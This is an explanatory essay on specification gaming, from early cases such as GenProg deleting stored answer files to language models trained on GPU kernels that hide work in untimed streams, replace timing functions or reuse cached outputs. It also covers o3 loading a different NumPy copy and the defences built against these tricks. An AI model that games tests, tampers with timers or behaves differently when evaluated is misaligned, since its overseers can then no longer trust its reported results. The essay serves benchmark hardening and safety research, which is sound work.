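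The 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues, a sequel to the one from 2018, has 26 cases from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved. It concentrates on behaviour that turned up during other research and mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will manipulate people.

None of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an agent rewarded for low processor or memory use. In the cases that involve these resources, they are a limit on the program or a weakness it exploited. The table lists the main cases that depend on resource or task measurements. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changed versions of them, and Eurisko was a program from the early 1980s that invented rules of thumb.

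| Case | Measured quantity | Intended quantity | Type | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg: empty list | Whether the output is in order | Whether the output is the whole input, in order | Gaming | More tests |
| GenProg: deleted files | Difference from a stored answer | Correctness of the output | Tampering | New scoring rule or a ban on the behaviour |
| GenProg: sleeping programs | Processor time, checked against a limit | Whether the program finishes | Gaming | New scoring rule or a ban on the behaviour |
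| Ofria's digital organisms | Replication rate in a separate test | Replication rate in the population | Gaming | Continuous tracking of each lineage |
| Tic-tac-toe player | Matches won | Skill at the game | Gaming | None reported |
| Eurisko's rule | Credit for valuable discoveries | Usefulness of the rule | Tampering | Protected code |

### GenProg and its tests

GenProg gives more offspring to programs that pass more tests. Lehman and colleagues point out that people write such tests with human programmers in mind, and that a human programmer would be unlikely to submit some of the solutions evolution finds.

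*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a set of lecture slides by one of GenProg's creators, gives the most direct account. An early trial used a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which send data to the server. The five tests covered other functions, such as fetching a page. GenProg closed the hole by removing support for POST requests altogether. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

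MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was sorted, and GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it has no items out of order. Checking that the output contained the same items as the input would have ruled this out.

Another set of tests compared each program's output with the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were clearly broken. Lehman and colleagues explain that one program had deleted the stored files when it ran. With the files missing, the scoring code gave a perfect score to that program and all its peers. This is tampering, because the program changed an input to the score. Storing the files where candidate programs cannot write, and counting a missing file as a failed test, would prevent it.

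*Specification Gaming Examples* describes this as GenProg learning to delete the files, which may be an overstatement. One random change that deleted the files was enough to corrupt the whole population's scores, because other programs then also got perfect scores whether or not they deleted anything. The deletion therefore gave the program no advantage over the others, and the account does not show that selection favoured it.

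GenProg also produced programs that slept forever. Weimer explains that this let them avoid a CPU-usage test for infinite loops. A looping program usually uses processor time until it reaches the test's limit, but a sleeping program uses almost none, so the limit never stops it. A limit on wall-clock time would stop both.

Weimer describes a test for infinite loops in this case, and Lehman and colleagues describe a limit within the fitness function. Neither describes a reward for low CPU use. Under a limit, a program that uses no processor time scores no higher than one that stays just below the maximum, whereas sleeping would earn a perfect score under the reward 1 − u from the background-service example.

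Neither account gives the sleeping programs' score, so it's unclear whether selection favoured them or they were just a nuisance to the researchers. Weimer lists them among the problems of sandboxing (isolating untrusted programs from the rest of the machine), along with programs that allocated memory in an endless loop. When memory runs out, Linux kills a process to free some, and it sometimes killed GenProg itself. A candidate doesn't benefit when the system that scores it is killed, so this was a hazard of running untrusted code rather than an exploit.

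Because of a different fault, GenProg produced a program that always crashed and was recorded as passing. When a program ends on a Unix system, its parent process receives a number in which some bits hold the exit code and others identify the signal that killed the program, if any. The test software for the language PHP and the GenProg code around it disagreed about how to read these bits. For example, code that reads only the exit-code bits can find a zero, which usually means success, after a crash. This counts as gaming because the program did not change how the number was read.

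Weimer recommends checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes can pass a test. An empty program would pass a test that only requires it to finish within ten seconds, or one that only checks that a particular error message is absent.

### Ofria's digital organisms

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete. An organism that performed certain tasks could execute its code faster, and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness to harmful mutations separately from replication speed, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving.

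Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first but then began to rise.

Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. The system therefore measured a low replication rate and left them in the population, where the inputs differed and they replicated quickly.

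Ofria's first fix was to draw the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but organisms evolved to perform the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. The test took place only when a mutation occurred, so an organism that passed could benefit from the task for much longer than the test lasted.

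The successful fix tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms no longer went through a separate test in which they could behave differently.

The organisms did replicate slowly during the test, so the measurement was accurate, but they were gaming it because they behaved differently outside the test. An engineer who measures a service's memory use only during a fixed benchmark runs the same risk.

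Later versions of the story differ from the original. *Specification Gaming Examples* ends with the organisms that performed tasks at random and leaves out the successful repair. Dharna and colleagues credit the discovery to Wilke and co-authors, who published the underlying research in 2001. They also write of the organisms' "understanding of the test". In the original account, the organisms didn't need to understand anything, because the system removed mutants that replicated quickly on the test inputs and kept those that stopped, which is enough to make stopping common.

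### Running an opponent out of memory

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was a neural network developed by evolutionary search. The network could choose squares extremely far away because its output format could express very large coordinates.

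An evolved player won many games immediately by moving to a distant square. The other players enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. A full grid of 10,000 by 10,000 squares takes 100 MB at one byte per square, more memory than most personal computers had in 1997.

The tournament counted the wins correctly under its own rules, so this was gaming. *Specification Gaming Examples* calls the moves invalid, but that is debatable because the board was supposed to be infinite. Lehman and colleagues don't mention a fix. The opponents could have avoided the crash by storing only the occupied squares.

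In this case, the player gained because its moves used up its opponents' memory, although memory was not part of its score. *Specification Gaming Examples* has a similar entry from 2008 about a strategy game in which evolution tended to remove losing players. Several players developed ways to crash the game, which spared them a loss. An agent on a shared server could likewise gain by using up a resource that is not part of its reward.

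### Eurisko and credit for others' work

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko searched for useful heuristics, or rules of thumb, including rules for finding more rules. It gave each heuristic a numerical value based partly on credit for valuable discoveries. One heuristic, H59, reached the highest possible value without discovering anything, by looking for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to their lists of authors.

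This was tampering, because the heuristic falsified a record that Eurisko used to calculate the heuristic's value. The programmers then moved part of the code to a protected section that heuristics could not modify. *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes the tampering to a game-playing agent that collected points. Eurisko did compete in a war game, which has its own entry on the list, but the false authorship concerned the program's internal values.

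Agents can also receive credit for others' work without falsifying a record. Dharna and colleagues describe training tasks based on the video game StarCraft II, in which learning agents control the units of an army. In early experiments the rewards rose as the researchers had hoped, but when they watched the games, they found that the agents had run outside the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, and the learning agents received the reward. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer intervened.

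The same tasks had earlier rewarded agents for the damage they inflicted. Some enemy units had shields that regenerated, and the agents let the shields recover so they could damage them again. The reward counted each point of damage correctly, but repeated damage did not bring the agents closer to winning. A task count has this weakness whenever an agent can undo or recreate work. For instance, an agent rewarded for each temporary file it deletes could create files just to delete them.

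### Faults in other parts of the measurement chain

Some cases in the collections don't involve CPU or memory but show faults that a resource measurement could share. In 2002, Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an electronic circuit that would oscillate steadily 25,000 times a second. They scored the output over a sample of 2 milliseconds, or about 50 oscillations. The best circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. It had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, which happened to be stable for 2 milliseconds at a time. The sampling was at fault, as it was with the task that ran between timer interrupts and registered no CPU use.

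In a Minecraft experiment, the reward function checked whether an item appeared in the agent's inventory. An agent could make an item appear there without crafting it by selecting it in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The item was useless, but the agent received the reward. The researchers suspected this was the main reason one version of the agent never learned even the steps that lead to a pickaxe. A reward based on crafting events would have avoided the problem, because the game did not register these false items as crafted.

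Lehman and colleagues describe a simulator for soft-bodied robots that used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, to save computing time. A creature's design therefore affected how finely its movement was simulated. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, whose lowest parts sank into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing them upwards, and the added energy let them vibrate quickly across the floor. To close the loophole, the researchers raised the minimum size, changed the time-step calculation and increased the damping on contact with the ground.

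### What anecdotes can establish

A single reliable case is enough to show that something can happen. The sleeping programs show that limiting processor time does not guarantee that a program will finish. Ofria's experience shows that a sensible repair can fail because evolution produces another way around it. The collections also give designers specific faults to look for, such as a check that accepts an empty answer or a score file that the program can delete.

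Case collections cannot show how often these failures occur, because nobody counted the ordinary runs. If each of the 90 submissions to Lehman and colleagues came from a different project, those projects could have been 1% of 9,000 or half of 180. The organisers then selected what they call a "greatest hits" collection, so the published cases are probably more surprising than the submissions as a whole.

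The collections could also be biased the other way, overrepresenting strange exploits and missing common, dull ones. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers often treat exploits as a distraction, fix the bug and carry on without publishing. An autoscaler that saves money by switching off a service may be too obvious a failure for anyone to report.

Some conclusions in the collections are stronger than this evidence supports. Dharna and colleagues compare a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips with a six-legged robot, described in the earlier collection, that walked on its elbows. Both moved with their feet almost entirely off the ground. They write that different algorithms routinely find similar exploits, and take this as support for the view that mischief is "the rule and not the exception". The two robots show that different search methods can find much the same solution,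 but two cases can't show what is usual. Krakovna and colleagues write that their list demonstrates the magnitude of the problem and the number of ways agents can game an objective, but the list supports the second claim much better than the first.

The proportions of different kinds of failure are also hard to interpret. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists far more cases of gaming than of tampering. The clearest cases of tampering are the deleted files and Eurisko's false authorship, and in both, the program could write to data that determined its score. Tampering may be rare on the list because many entries come from simulators and games, where agents usually can't alter how their reward is computed. The absence of agents rewarded for low CPU or memory use could likewise mean only that few people built such agents or reported on them.

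The quality of the sources varies too. Lehman and colleagues relied on people who took part in the work, although some were recalling events from two decades earlier. The DeepMind list's sources include peer-reviewed papers, videos and a tweet. One entry relevant to resource measurements describes an evolved image classifier that inferred the correct labels from timing differences that depended on where the images were stored on the hard drive. The entry's only source is a comment on Hacker News.

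Newer collections are larger and more systematic. *SpecBench* cites TRACE, which has 517 records of agents' behaviour covering 54 categories of exploit, and Terminal Wrench, which has 331 exploitable tasks and 3,632 recorded exploits. These totals don't show how often exploits occur either, because the collections focus on exploits. To estimate that rate, researchers have to choose the tasks in advance and count every run, as some tests of coding agents do.

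## Agents rewarded for fast code: timing exploits and their detection

Researchers have kept fuller counts of exploits by systems that write fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one step of a larger computation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. It is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. Few engineers can write good GPU kernels, so several groups have trained language models to write them, with running time as part of the reward.

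In a typical task, the model receives a correct but slow program written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and must write a faster one that produces the same output. An evaluation harness compiles the new program, checks that its output matches the original's on random inputs, and times both. KernelBench, the benchmark most of these groups use, has 250 such tasks, from single operations to whole neural networks.

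Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, gave each submission the score

S = 0 if the output is wrong

S = 0.3 + T_baseline / T_kernel if the output is correct

T_baseline is PyTorch's running time and T_kernel is the submission's. A correct program that matches PyTorch scores 1.3, and one twice as fast scores 2.3. The ratio T_baseline/T_kernel has no upper limit, so a program with a single false timing can outscore legitimate programs, as in the earlier speed-up example. When Baronio and colleagues also tried giving credit to programs that merely compiled or ran, the model tended to write programs that compiled but were incorrect.

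### Why a GPU is hard to time

A program on the main processor sends each kernel to the GPU through a queue, called a stream, and carries on without waiting for the result. The GPU runs the kernels in a stream in order, but it can process several streams at once. A harness that stopped its clock as soon as the submitted program returned would measure only the time taken to queue the work, which may be a small fraction of the time the GPU needs to finish it.

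Harnesses therefore place two markers in the stream. The GPU records the time when it reaches each one, and the difference is taken as the running time. This measures only work in the stream that contains the markers. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that KernelBench put both markers in the main stream. Suppose a submission moves 10 ms of work to a second stream, leaving 0.1 ms of overhead between the markers. The harness records only the 0.1 ms. It waits for every stream to finish before it checks the output, so the output is correct, but the GPU has already recorded the end time and the submission appears about 100 times faster than it is.

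Programs also have legitimate reasons to use several streams, such as running independent work in parallel, and the timer can miss work in ways that look like ordinary bugs. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay later. The recording missed the main kernel because that kernel ran in a different stream. The first pass computed the right answer and passed the correctness check, but the timed replays did nothing.

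Timings are noisy even when the code doesn't exploit the timer. Li and colleagues saw large differences between runs of identical code, especially on shared GPUs. They gave each evaluation its own GPU and ran the original and new programs in random order for 30 minutes. They then split the readings into seven groups, discarded the evaluation if the groups disagreed too much, and otherwise used the median of the group averages. If a speedup was above 3x, or more than twice the previous best, they repeated the test on another GPU and required the results to agree within 10%. These steps address the problem, described earlier, of selecting on noisy timings. They don't detect code that hides work in a second stream, because it produces the same false reading every time.

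### What the clock and the checker fail to record

| Exploit | What the harness fails to record | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Work in another stream or a background thread | Work outside the timed interval | Gaming |
| Output that the program computes only when the checker reads it | Work outside the timed interval | Gaming |
| Result stored during the check and reused in timed runs | Whether the timed run did the computation | Gaming |
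| Altered timing function | The true running time | Tampering |
| Lower numerical precision | Errors smaller than the tolerance | Gaming |
| Library call in place of a new kernel | Whether the new kernel did the work | Gaming |

Users of the CUDA-L1 code on GitHub found the second exploit. The program returned an object that looked like a finished result but held only the inputs. It multiplied them when the checker compared the object with the correct answer, after the timer had stopped.

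A program can benefit from storing its results because the harness runs it many times. In Li and colleagues' experiments, some programs labelled each stored output with the memory address of its input. When a new input occupied an old address, the program returned the old output. The checker should have rejected these outputs, but its tolerance let a few through. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related exploit in KernelBench, in which a kernel does nothing and its output occupies memory that still holds the reference answer. Both exploits count as gaming because the programs reuse data without changing how the harness computes the score.

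Altering the timer is tampering. The submission often runs in the same Python process as the harness, and Python lets it replace the harness's timing function with one that returns any number. Lin and colleagues classify both altering the timer and lowering numerical precision as "environment manipulation", but only altering the timer changes an input to the reward.

Lower precision means storing numbers with fewer digits. GPUs usually compute much faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. For a result between 1 and 2, rounding to the common 16-bit format adds an error of at most 0.0005. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) allows differences of up to 0.001, so this error would pass its check. It would typically exceed the first limit that CANN Bench sets for 32-bit results, an average relative error of about 0.012%. Lin and colleagues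 accept lower precision if the output meets tight tolerances and has the same data type as the input, because some problems don't need all 32 bits. Whether a program counts as an exploit or a sensible optimisation can therefore depend on the tolerance.

Some programs in Li and colleagues' experiments reduced the size of the problem, for example by processing a smaller batch of data. If the smaller size applies only inside the submission, this is gaming. If the harness builds its test using the size set in the submission, the submission has changed an input to the score, which is tampering.

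### The AI CUDA Engineer and CUDA-L1

In early 2025 the company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. Sakana corrected its results the same year. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), a follow-up by Sakana researchers, gives examples of kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The researchers built a stricter harness, robust-kbench, in response.

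Sakana's public archive holds about 30,000 kernels, and later researchers had to work around the exploits in it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses the archive for a comparison on 59 problems, starting with the fastest kernel listed as correct for each. Sorting by speed brings exploits to the top, so a reviewing model reads the code. If it finds gaming, or code that only calls PyTorch, the comparison moves to the next fastest kernel. The researchers did not rerun the kernels, so the comparison still relies on Sakana's own timings.

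Li and colleagues trained their model first to write working programs and then to make them faster. In the first version, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) ran work on extra streams that KernelBench's timer didn't measure, and the average speedup was 18x. They changed the timer to wait for the extra streams before recording the end time. After this and other fixes, they report an average speedup of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x.

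The average is so far above the median because a few programs were much faster than the rest, with the fastest reaching 120 times the original speed. A very large speedup can be genuine. One task multiplied a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by a second matrix. The original program did the full multiplication, while the new one scaled each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry and ran 64 times as fast. For an N × N diagonal matrix and an N × M second matrix, this reduces the number of multiplications from N²M to NM.

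Li and colleagues' prompt forbids storing earlier results and changing problem sizes, but they found that prompting alone did not stop the timing exploit. During training, a second model checks a program whenever its reward jumps, using the three most similar cases from a database of known exploits. The researchers also limit each normalised reward to 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so that one extreme reading cannot dominate training. This limit also applies to legitimate speedups, so the diagonal shortcut might earn no more reward than a much smaller improvement.

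### Models that avoided writing the kernel

Baronio and colleagues first tried to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which could rarely write a correct kernel. It often copied the PyTorch program it was supposed to replace, or wrote a program that fell back on the original. These programs produced correct output but ran no faster, and the timer recorded this accurately.

Copying earned only about 1.3 points, but the training method magnified that reward. For each group of attempts at the same task, the method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in 16 copies the original and the other 15 fail, the copy's reward is nearly four standard deviations above the average. A reward of 130 would give the same result, because the standard deviation grows in proportion.

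A 32-billion-parameter model had a better chance of earning reward honestly, but it still avoided the hard part of some tasks that required several operations in one kernel. It combined the simple operations and left the computationally heavy one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. Their final model produced a correct kernel for 82% of test tasks, up from 56% before training, and its average speedup rose from 0.53 to 1.10. The rule also gives zero reward to a legitimate program that leaves one operation to PyTorch because PyTorch's version is already the fastest.

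Tehrani and colleagues, at the company Makora, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPUs. Their reward is 0 for a wrong answer and otherwise

V = σ(1 + speedup − 1.8), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

They measure the speedup against PyTorch's optimising compiler. A correct program that only matches the compiler earns 0.55, one that is twice as fast earns 0.77, and one that is ten times as fast earns 0.9999. A false speedup of 100 would therefore add almost nothing to an honest speedup of 10. A program that hands the task to PyTorch, by contrast, can earn about half the maximum reward when an honest attempt that fails earns nothing. This may be why none of the six types of hack they describe involves the clock:

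- calling PyTorch's operation directly
- calling it and passing the result through a kernel that only copies data
- running a kernel that adds zero or multiplies by one
- running a real kernel and ignoring its output
- placing the new kernel in a branch that never runs
- defining a kernel and never calling it.

All six are gaming, because they leave the output check and the timer intact. To detect them, Tehrani and colleagues first trace which functions are referenced from the program's starting point, and give zero reward if none is a custom kernel. This catches a kernel that is defined but never referenced, but it can miss one in a branch that never runs, because the trace doesn't check which conditions are true. GPT-5 then reviews the programs that pass. The trained model also started from GPT-5, so it and the reviewer may overlook the same things.

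After fine-tuning, the share of correct answers on the first attempt rose from 43.7% to 77.0%. The share that beat PyTorch's compiler rose less, from 14.8% to 21.8%. Tehrani and colleagues attribute the smaller gain partly to the reward's low weight on speed.

### Real software and NVIDIA's count

The GSO benchmark asks models to speed up established software, such as the numerical library NumPy. A solution must pass correctness tests and reach at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. GSO includes a hack detector in which GPT-5 reads the tests, the expert's change and the model's change, then gives several independent verdicts, with the majority deciding. The detector judged about 30% of attempts to be hacks. Correctness tests caught many of these, but hacks that passed them made up 18% of all attempts. When solutions also had to meet the 95% speed requirement, the rate fell to between 1%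 and 5%, because most of the tricks were too crude to match an expert.

In one attempt, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the measurement by making the tests load a different copy of NumPy from the one it was supposed to improve, so the harness timed the wrong software. In another attempt, a model gamed the tests. It had to detect whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, but it checked only the first, middle and last. That method accepts 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 and returns the wrong rows, but no test contained such a list. METR, an independent evaluator, has reported similar behaviour in general-purpose agents.

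Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA provide the most detailed breakdown. They ran their own optimising agents on all 235 problems in their benchmark, which were taken from 124 AI models, and used runtime checks and a reviewing model to inspect every submission. The harness rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, which implies a total of about 4,060.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Type |
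|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | 6.4% | Gaming |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Tampering |
| Work in hidden streams | 100 | 2.5% | Gaming |
| Reused stored output | 67 | 1.6% | Gaming |
| Others, such as background threads | 29 | 0.7% | Gaming |

Tampering therefore accounts for 23% of the detected exploits, a larger share than the case collections suggest. A likely reason is that these programs had enough access to the timer to replace it.

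These percentages don't show whether exploits are becoming more or less common, because the studies counted different things. Li and colleagues counted final programs, one per task. GSO's developers counted attempts, including failed ones. NVIDIA's researchers counted every submission from agents that could submit repeatedly and build on one another's work. All the counts also omit undetected exploits.

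### Comparing a time with the hardware's limit

Speedup over existing software is an awkward reward because it depends on how good that software was. In Lin and colleagues' data, programs with the same threefold speedup had achieved anywhere from less than 20% to more than 80% of the possible improvement. Their alternative compares the running time with the least time the hardware allows:

T_SOL = max(arithmetic operations / operations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second)

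SOL stands for "speed of light", an engineering nickname for a physical limit. One task, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, has to move about 126 MB, which takes 0.016 ms at the GPU's 8 TB per second. The arithmetic takes 0.06 ms even at full speed. The bound is the longer of the two times, 0.06 ms.

The score also uses a baseline time T_b from an existing program:

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

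T_k is the submission's measured time. With a bound of 50 and a baseline of 100, the results are:

| Measured time | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 / (100 + 50) | 0.33 |
| 100 | 50 / (50 + 50) | 0.50 |
| 75 | 50 / (25 + 50) | 0.67 |
| 60 | 50 / (10 + 50) | 0.83 |
| 50 | 50 / (0 + 50) | 1.00 |
| 40 | 50 / (−10 + 50) | 1.25, so audit |

If the bound is right, a time of 40 is physically impossible, so Lin and colleagues treat it as a reason to inspect both the submission and the bound. A speedup reward would record the same time as a speedup of 2.5, without flagging it for inspection.

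Gao and colleagues at Huawei use a score of the same form for a different type of AI chip, the Ascend 910B2. They calculate how long each of the chip's six kinds of processing unit would need if all of them worked at once, and take the longest time. They then look for the arrangement that makes this time shortest, and use the result as the limit. If a program beats the limit, they consider whether the limit is too loose, the program exploited the measurement, or the model of the chip left something out.

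They don't cap scores at 1. The formula isn't always well-defined for times below the bound, although they write that it is. With a bound of 50 and a baseline of 80, the denominator is zero at a measured time of 20, and any shorter time gets a negative score. A harness that used the score directly as a training reward would need to withhold it until someone had completed the audit.

A program can also beat the bound without cheating. Lin and colleagues calculate the bound from the sizes of the data and ignore the values, so it doesn't account for shortcuts that depend on the data's structure. For the diagonal matrix in CUDA-L1, for example, a bound based on the full multiplication would count N²M multiplications, but a correct program needs only NM. With a large matrix, that program could finish in less than the supposed minimum time.

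The bound also misses moderate cheating. A program that takes 100 but hides enough work for the timer to record 60 scores 0.83 and triggers no audit. The check works best against large false speedups, such as the 50- to 120-fold ones in the Sakana follow-up.

### Defences and their cost to honest programs

Running each submission in a separate process prevents it from affecting later ones. Lin and colleagues also prepare the correct outputs and reference timings elsewhere, and stop any process after 300 seconds. Separation protects only what is outside the process, so the harness still needs to check any timer that runs inside it. Isolation can also make correct programs fail. In one automatically hardened harness, this happened because running each trial in its own process or thread changed GPU settings that some programs relied on.

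Fresh inputs make stored results less useful. Li and colleagues test each program on 1,000 random inputs, after finding that the five used in earlier work were too few. Lin and colleagues copy the inputs before every timed run and shift their memory addresses by 256 bytes, so a program cannot find an old output by its address. They also clear the GPU's cache, a small fast memory that might still hold data from the previous run. CANN Bench keeps 80 hidden test cases for each operation alongside 20 public ones, though a developer whose program fails a hidden case has less information for finding the bug. CANN Bench can also repeat the correctness check on new inputs, but its default leaderboard settings use a single trial.

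To protect the timer, Lin and colleagues' harness records where important functions are stored in memory and checks before and after each run that these locations haven't changed. It also counts active threads, rejects outputs that aren't ordinary finished arrays, and forbids multiple streams. The ban on streams has the clearest drawback, because it rules out a legitimate technique that the compiled baseline may use. Lin and colleagues accept this because large computations for language models usually gain little from multiple streams. Gao and colleagues also restrict streams, because their software cannot yet reliably observe every one. Li and colleagues' fix instead allows extra streams and waits for them to finish, but it works only for streams that the harness tracks.

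The harness's memory management can favour some programs. Lin and colleagues use PyTorch's standard memory allocator, which may hold on to memory after a program has finished with it. This can disadvantage programs written without PyTorch on tasks that fill more than half of the GPU's memory.

Code review by a language model can catch exploits that no fixed rule describes, such as a program that recognises repeated inputs by their content, but only if the model can read the program. Some submissions to NVIDIA's benchmark bypassed source review because they contained ready-made machine code disguised as text. Gao and colleagues leave such files to human reviewers. Lin and colleagues also have a person check every program that might become a new baseline, because an exploit in a baseline would distort the scores of all later submissions. Li and colleagues call the language model only after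 a jump in reward, which saves effort but can miss an exploit that improves the score gradually.

Another approach is to install the kernel in a complete system and measure whether the system gets faster. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 31 tasks built from changes engineers made to widely used AI software. A submission succeeds if it passes the same unit tests as the engineers' version, doesn't reduce the accuracy of the AI model that runs on it, and is at least 98% as fast as the engineers' version. Across five language models, 43% of attempts passed all unit tests, but only 19% succeeded. Most of the gap probably reflects ordinary mistakes, since a kernel can be correct on small tests and still lose accuracy or speed in a full system.

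Huang and colleagues argue that whole-system speed is hard to raise without a genuine improvement. Work hidden in another stream and results computed late both still delay the system's answer. However, whole-system timing is less sensitive to changes in a single kernel. If a kernel accounts for 4% of the total running time, making it twice as fast saves only 2%, while repeated runs in their tests varied by about 1%. If the same kernel took 50% longer, the total would grow by 2% and the kernel would still pass the 98% requirement. The tests also take much more work to build. Huang and colleagues examined about 2,000 software changes by hand to obtain their 31 tasks.

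### Hardening a benchmark automatically

Developers usually repair a harness after someone finds an exploit. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automates both the search for exploits and the repair. One language-model agent tries to pass the test without doing the task, a second changes the harness to block any exploit the first finds, and a solver checks that a legitimate solution still passes. The process repeats until the first agent fails or the budget runs out. Tasks that use the same harness also share repairs. In the final KernelBench harness for one task, every repair came from work on other tasks.

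For the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one used for hardening, turned 15 exploit strategies from public reports into 133 attacks on KernelBench. The original harness accepted 62% of these attacks, and the final one accepted none. The acceptance rate fell from 76% to 0% for attacks that Gemini devised without hints, and from 61% to 0% for attacks by Claude Opus 4.7.

The unedited final harness also rejected every honest kernel, because a repair had blocked the standard PyTorch function for loading custom GPU code. Nobody noticed because Zhong and colleagues, to save time, had used KernelBench's reference program as the solver on this benchmark, and that program never calls the function. They then had the repairing model relax the overly strict defences. The harness then accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's, and still blocked all the attacks.

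The attack rate by itself can be misleading. After five rounds, the unedited harness rejected all of Gemini's unhinted attacks, but it also rejected every honest program. Relaxing it let the honest programs through again, along with 61% of the attacks. The relaxed version from the second round had accepted only 2% of those attacks, so the defences did not improve steadily. The relaxed versions tested from the eighth round onwards blocked every attack and still accepted most honest programs.

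The 0% result has limits. Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reported speedup was at least 12, so an exploit with a false speedup of 5 would count as blocked. They chose this threshold partly to exclude low-precision programs they considered arguably legitimate. They also generated the attacks once and reused them against every version, so the attacking models could not adapt to the new defences. The attacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds.

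Hardening was less effective on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests general work at a computer's command line. The success rate of known exploits fell from 50% to 39%, and that of unhinted attacks fell from 39% to 17%. The pass rate of honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, repairing a statistical program, the new harness compared intermediate calculations with a reference. This blocked programs that falsely reported success, but it also rejected honest solutions that reasonably changed the calculation.

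Some tasks cannot be made safe by changing the harness. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. The result looks like an ordinary deletion from inside the isolated environment where the test runs. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such a task needs a different test environment, where the harness can observe the disk itself.

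## What changes when the agent can see its measurements and scoring code

Many of the agents that wrote GPU kernels could see their scores between attempts, and some could reach the code that timed the kernels. If an agent can see its own CPU readings, it may find and use an exploit more easily, but seeing them doesn't give it a reason to do so. Hiding the readings isn't always the right fix, because the agent may need them to do its job.

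### What visibility adds to the incentive

An agent can learn to exploit a CPU counter it has never read, because the incentive comes from the reward. In the causal diagrams described earlier, showing the agent a reading only adds an arrow into its decision, which doesn't give it a reason to control that reading. A comparison of two related language models fits this account. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. Both were tested under the same protocol, though this is only one family of models.

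A language model under evaluation usually receives no reward for its score, so any tendency to raise it must come from earlier training. If that training taught the model to pursue scores in general, it may do so only when it detects that a score exists, so making the score visible can trigger that behavior.

Visibility mainly helps the agent find an exploit. An agent that can read its scoring code can look for mistakes in it. It might see, for example, that its reward is 1 − u and that u comes from a file it can overwrite. Without the code, it would have to discover this by accident.

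A visible reading also lets an agent test an exploit within one attempt. Suppose the background-service agent can choose among 20 delays before starting its work, and only one fits the computation between timer interrupts. If the agent sees nothing until the attempt ends and tries one delay per attempt, it has a 5% chance of picking the right one. With a reading of u every five seconds, it can try all 20 delays in 100 seconds and keep the one that lowers the reading.

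Finally, an agent can use a visible measurement to tell when it is being tested, and behave well only then. It doesn't need to see its score to do this, since Ofria's digital organisms recognised their test from the inputs alone.

### What hiding a reading costs

A controller needs to see the load to manage it. Suppose a service receives 100 requests a second half the time and 300 the other half, and each copy of the service handles 100. A controller that can't see the current load must run three copies all the time to avoid failures. One that can see it can switch between one copy and three, and needs only two on average.

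Coding agents also use their tests legitimately. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents extended software through a series of requests. When agents could see the tests for earlier requests, the tests helped them avoid breaking existing features and showed them the names and conventions that later requests relied on.

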